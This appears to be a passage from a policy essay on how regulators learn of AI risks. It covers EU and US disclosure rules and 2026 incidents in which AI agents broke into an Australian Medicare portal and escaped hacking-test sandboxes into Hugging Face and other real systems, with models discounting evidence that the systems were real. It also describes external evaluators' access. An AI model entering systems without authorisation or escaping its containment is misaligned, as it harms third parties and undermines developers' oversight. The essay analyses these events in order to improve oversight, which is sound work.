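In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code must consider r because it threatens public health. If r counts as systemic, the developer has to analyze it, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if not, and tell the AI Office about it in its report. If people died, the developer would have to report a serious incident.

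The developer could still argue that this is not a systemic risk, because much simpler ordering software might make the same mistake. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Where there is doubt about the types of risk, the Code asks signatories to interpret them in good faith, in light of how probable and severe the harm is. But the developer makes this judgment first, and the AI Office cannot dispute it if it doesn't know about the risk. English insurance law at least judged disclosure by the standard of a prudent insurer, not by the discloser's own opinion.

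A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. The Commission might then learn about r by requesting the developer's documentation.

### What regulators were missing

It is hard to count the risks that developers know about but regulators have never considered, because anyone counting them would have to know them all. The available evidence is indirect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

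Before any of these laws took effect, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that regulators had often been "caught off-guard". Early drafts of the AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models that the Act's systemic-risk rules now cover. Those drafts are a good example of a list with an item missing, whether or not the drafters had heard of such models.

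Their proposal puts raising awareness first among the goals of reporting. Developers would report the results of their internal risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and "near misses", meaning harms that could have happened but didn't. Because r came from an internal safety test, it would fit this scheme more easily than it fits SB 53.

Besides governments, other developers would receive information about risks and remedies, but only if they contributed some themselves. Independent experts would also receive it and would advise governments on what to ask for. Their advice addresses unawareness most directly, since an outside expert could add a question that the regulator had missed and the developer would prefer not to answer.

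In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 measures that providers might take. They rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information highest, with 70 to 91 percent agreeing that these measures were effective, depending on the type of risk. The experts gave these ratings before any of the reporting duties applied, so the ratings can't show whether the reporting now in place works.

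### A model in which the regulator knows the risk

Economists have begun to model AI regulation formally. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer whose product may harm people who don't use it. The developer is more optimistic than society about the size of this harm, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

This private optimism undermines the usual remedy of charging the developer for the harm it causes. Suppose each user gains 10 from the product, and society expects 12 of harm to others per user while the developer expects only 4. If the developer pays for actual harm afterwards, it expects to keep 6 per user and releases the product. A tax of 12 per user, set in advance, would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes set in advance may lead to too much experimentation in the short run.

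In the proposed solution, the regulator first either approves the product or requires a trial on a number of users that she chooses. If she requires a trial, she uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release. This achieves the best outcome for society, and she doesn't need to find out what the developer believes because she makes each decision using her own estimates.

But the regulator needs to know what kind of harm is at stake. In the model, both sides have the same harm in mind and disagree only about its likely size. The trial also produces a public signal, so the developer has no results to hide. The regulator is uncertain about p but aware of q. Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on risks that are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model", which is close to awareness of unawareness, but their model doesn't include such risks.

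A trial might still uncover a harm that nobody had listed, since real users do things that testers don't expect. Whether it would uncover r depends on its size. In the model, the chance that a trial with μ users produces information is

(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, and α describes how quickly the chance rises with the size of the trial. The hospital shortage appears only when most hospitals use the same model, so κ is close to the whole market. With α equal to 1, a trial covering 1 percent of hospitals would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem.

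Guerreiro and colleagues also cite work by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, and more competition between firms makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information. This is a reason to be cautious about the hope, based on the disclosure models, that a rival would speak up.

None of the unawareness models described earlier has an AI regulator in it. Applying them to these laws is therefore an inference.

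### The case against asking for everything

Hochul's objection to the first RAISE Act is natural, because a developer can check whether a danger is on California's list but can't be sure it has reported every risk a regulator might later consider important. If the penalty is high, the safe response is to report everything, as some companies did under the insurance and chemicals rules.

Broad duties also cost more to meet and to supervise. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the EU's computing threshold. The Code lets smaller companies give less detail. In New York, large developers will pay the new office's running costs.

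Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Both state laws let developers redact them from published documents, but a developer must generally describe what it has removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that something has been left out, and a sceptical official can ask about it, as the aware buyer could when the seller left out the feature. But if a developer leaves out r because no question covers it, nothing in the document shows the official that it is missing.

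The vagueness could also be reduced without going back to a list of mechanisms. California could keep its size threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage) and drop the requirement that the model be doing one of three things. Developers would then have to report r. They would still have to judge which risks were foreseeable and material, as they already do.

Someone must also be able to understand an unfamiliar report. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs praised the AI Office's staff but said it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development". They recommended a separate unit to do this.

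## What regulators learned from AI incidents and outside evaluators in 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how news of an AI risk reaches a government in practice. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In the other, models from several companies got into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Both left enough dated records to show who knew what and when.

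### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first weeks of the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

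| Australian date | What happened | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **June 19** | The agent enters the portal | Nobody |
| **By August 12** | OpenAI reviews old records and documents the case | OpenAI's security team |
| **September 10** | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | Nobody, because the email goes unnoticed |
| **September 11** | Staff make their daily check of the mailbox | Security staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
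| **September 15** | The agency confirms the weakness | The national cyber security authorities |
| **About September 19** | Word reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, among others |
| **September 24** | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. (The usual figure of 84 counts from June 18, the US date of the breach.) For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of runs. A duty to disclose, however strict, would not have helped during this period, because OpenAI had nothing to disclose. The government had not noticed the breach either, and Albanese said investigators would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*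 (2026).

OpenAI delayed disclosure for the next 29 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the company seems to have handled a break-in by its own agent much like a routine bug report. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws it finds in other people's software, calls for an internal review and then a private message, preferably to a security address. The email to Services Australia closely fits that procedure, which suggests but does not establish that OpenAI was following the policy. The policy is voluntary and explains how to report a weakness, but it does not cover telling a government that OpenAI's own system has exploited one.

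According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track".

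The prime minister's office did not hear for another nine days. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the public service, admitted that the agency could better manage the mailbox, which also attracts hoaxes.

Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and the government plans to introduce one in 2027. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report certain incidents. A similar rule would have roughly halved the 29 days that passed after discovery, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. To shorten those, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents.

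Unawareness explains little of why the email sat in the agency's mailbox. An agency with a mailbox for security tips knows that somebody might break into its systems, and the email would have sat there even if the intruder had been a person. The agency may never have thought of an AI agent breaking in during ordinary research, since this was apparently the first known case on a government website.

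After July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, an Australian official could also have asked whether OpenAI's agents had entered any government systems. Until August, an honest reply would have been "not that we know of", which would have falsely reassured her even though she had asked the right question. The disclosure models described earlier leave out this possibility because the seller in them always knows what it is selling.

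### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test how well a model can hack by asking it to find hidden information in a made-up network. The models run without some of their usual safeguards, so the test is safe only if they can't reach real systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then began checking its own records.

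| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| **January to July** | Anthropic's models reach real systems in four incidents, and OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face | Nobody at Anthropic; OpenAI and outside researchers after about a week |
| **July 21** | OpenAI publishes the Hugging Face case | The public; the European Commission had heard beforehand |
| **July 23–24** | Anthropic reviews 141,006 test runs and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
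| **July 27** | Anthropic contacts its testing partner and the three organizations | The partner and the two organizations that Anthropic could reach |
| **July 30** | Anthropic publishes the three incidents | The public; the Commission had heard beforehand |
| **August** | Anthropic finds a fourth incident, from January | Anthropic, and then those affected |
| **September** | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident | The public |

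The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems without authorization.

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this to be true. The connection was an ordinary mistake, and the company lists checks that might have caught it. The models' behaviour once connected is harder to classify. In its September assessment, Anthropic writes that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. But it does not regard the behaviour as a new kind, because it had already reported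 milder cases of recklessness and of reasoning that favoured carrying on.

So the company had most of the ideas it needed but had not combined them, a kind of gap that Fagin and Halpern's lists can represent.

OpenAI's announcement contained no information about Anthropic's systems, but it led Anthropic to consider the combination and search its own systems, which took a day to produce results. In earlier models, the regulator could hope that a competitor would inform it. Here the competitor prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic then informed the regulator.

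Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because it had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence to the contrary. It attributed the earlier account partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

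The July count was also wrong, because an AI agent that helped select the records to search had missed some of them. Anthropic discovered this while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A regulator who sets a short deadline should therefore treat the first report as a draft and require the developer to correct it.

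A regulator may also hear about an incident from someone other than the developer first. Reuters reported, based on published research and two sources, that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on September 7 that the company had filed a report but did not say exactly when. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

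The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar problem by testing agents itself rather than asking developers. It ran agents through one fictional scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the actions. The institute had given that agent internet access on purpose, so this was not the same mistake as Anthropic's. A government that can run the models itself may discover behaviour that neither it nor the developer had thought to ask about. But the institute gets its access through voluntary agreements, which a company could end.

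### Whether the AI Act covers a test

Both companies had promised to report serious incidents when they signed the EU's Code of Practice. But the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against them when they briefed it in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office, that the Commission could interview company staff during investigations, and that it had opened a channel for whistleblowers.

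In October, on the advice of its scientific panel, the Commission sent both companies requests for information. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It received the replies on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

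Asking a developer how many incidents it has had helps an official who may have missed some, because a truthful answer has to include incidents she has never heard of. But the developer can only count the incidents it has found. If the Commission had asked Anthropic on July 31, the honest answer would have been three.

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has any power here. As MLex (2026) explains, the Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption is sensible because developers run these tests to find dangers before release, and might run fewer if each one created legal duties.

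Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would let the Commission investigate an escape, but it would not entitle officials to learn beforehand, when the information would be most useful, that a developer had sealed its tests badly.

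A broader reading relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that view prevails, the Commission could ask about containment before anything went wrong.

Both companies volunteered these incidents to the Commission, so doubts about the law did not stop it from hearing about them. Anthropic itself didn't know about its cases for most of the time that regulators didn't, and it told those affected within three days of finding the first three, so late disclosure explains little of the regulators' ignorance. The Commission's rules already listed cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control as risks, so its officials could have asked about containment at any point.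 Legal power matters more once an incident is known, because a company that volunteers the existence of an incident may be less willing to volunteer its risk assessments.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can look at records before the company decides what is worth reporting. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

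In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-level access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and the research labs Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes many of OpenAI's terms, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's.

| | What they examine | What they can see | What they can publish |
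|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Their findings, with narrow redactions that they may criticize in public |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Four claims about models secretly working against their developer | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff, over four months | Two reports, with redactions whose effect they may explain |
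| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model and records from that run | Their findings, subject to redaction |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality and coverage of tests for misbehaviour | Selected models, tests, results, documents and staff, over six weeks | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

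Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than those of a pilot earlier in the year, in which the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two nonprofits published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what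 OpenAI had redacted.

The companies give reasons for limiting evaluators' access. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors and it fears leaks. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it adds that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. These reasons seem sound for withholding architecture and customer data, but they are weaker grounds for choosing which employees an evaluator may talk to, since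 the evaluators are already bound to confidentiality.

### Does an agreed scope exclude the unknown?

OpenAI says the access should help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The way an agreement defines the scope determines whether the access can do this.

Apollo checks a set of claims, for example that training did not reward models for subverting their developer. It may well find unexpected evidence against a claim, but each claim concerns a problem that OpenAI already fears. METR instead examines material from one OpenAI training run, where it can set its own priorities and look for any misbehaviour, including kinds that the existing tests and monitors missed. This gives METR more room to find problems that OpenAI did not anticipate, though only in that run. METR had proposed a broad survey, and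 OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

In the previous section's hypothetical risk r, copies of one model all cut their orders for the same drug. Apollo's claims don't cover r, because the model is not working against anyone. METR would find r at OpenAI only if the training run happened to include something similar. At Anthropic, METR's staff might hear about it from the employee who ran the test.

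Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues for interviewing staff because "they tell you what you're missing." An evaluator can ask an employee "what else should I have asked?" without knowing where to look. Under Apollo's agreement, however, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved gets in touch, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an evaluator has to know whom to ask for, and an employee with an awkward concern may not want the company to know he raised it. According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat either.

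Even with wider access, evaluators would still have to choose which files to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from a publisher whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, notes that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face case. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

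Even so, outside review can uncover incidents before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing records for METR. Nobody had asked about the January transcripts, and the company might never have looked at them if the agreement had covered only the three known incidents.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator and can report a tentative suspicion the same day. METR works independently, at a company that chose to let it in, and officials who rely on its published findings will see them only after any redactions. If METR objects to a redaction, the Commission could use its own powers to request the missing passage.
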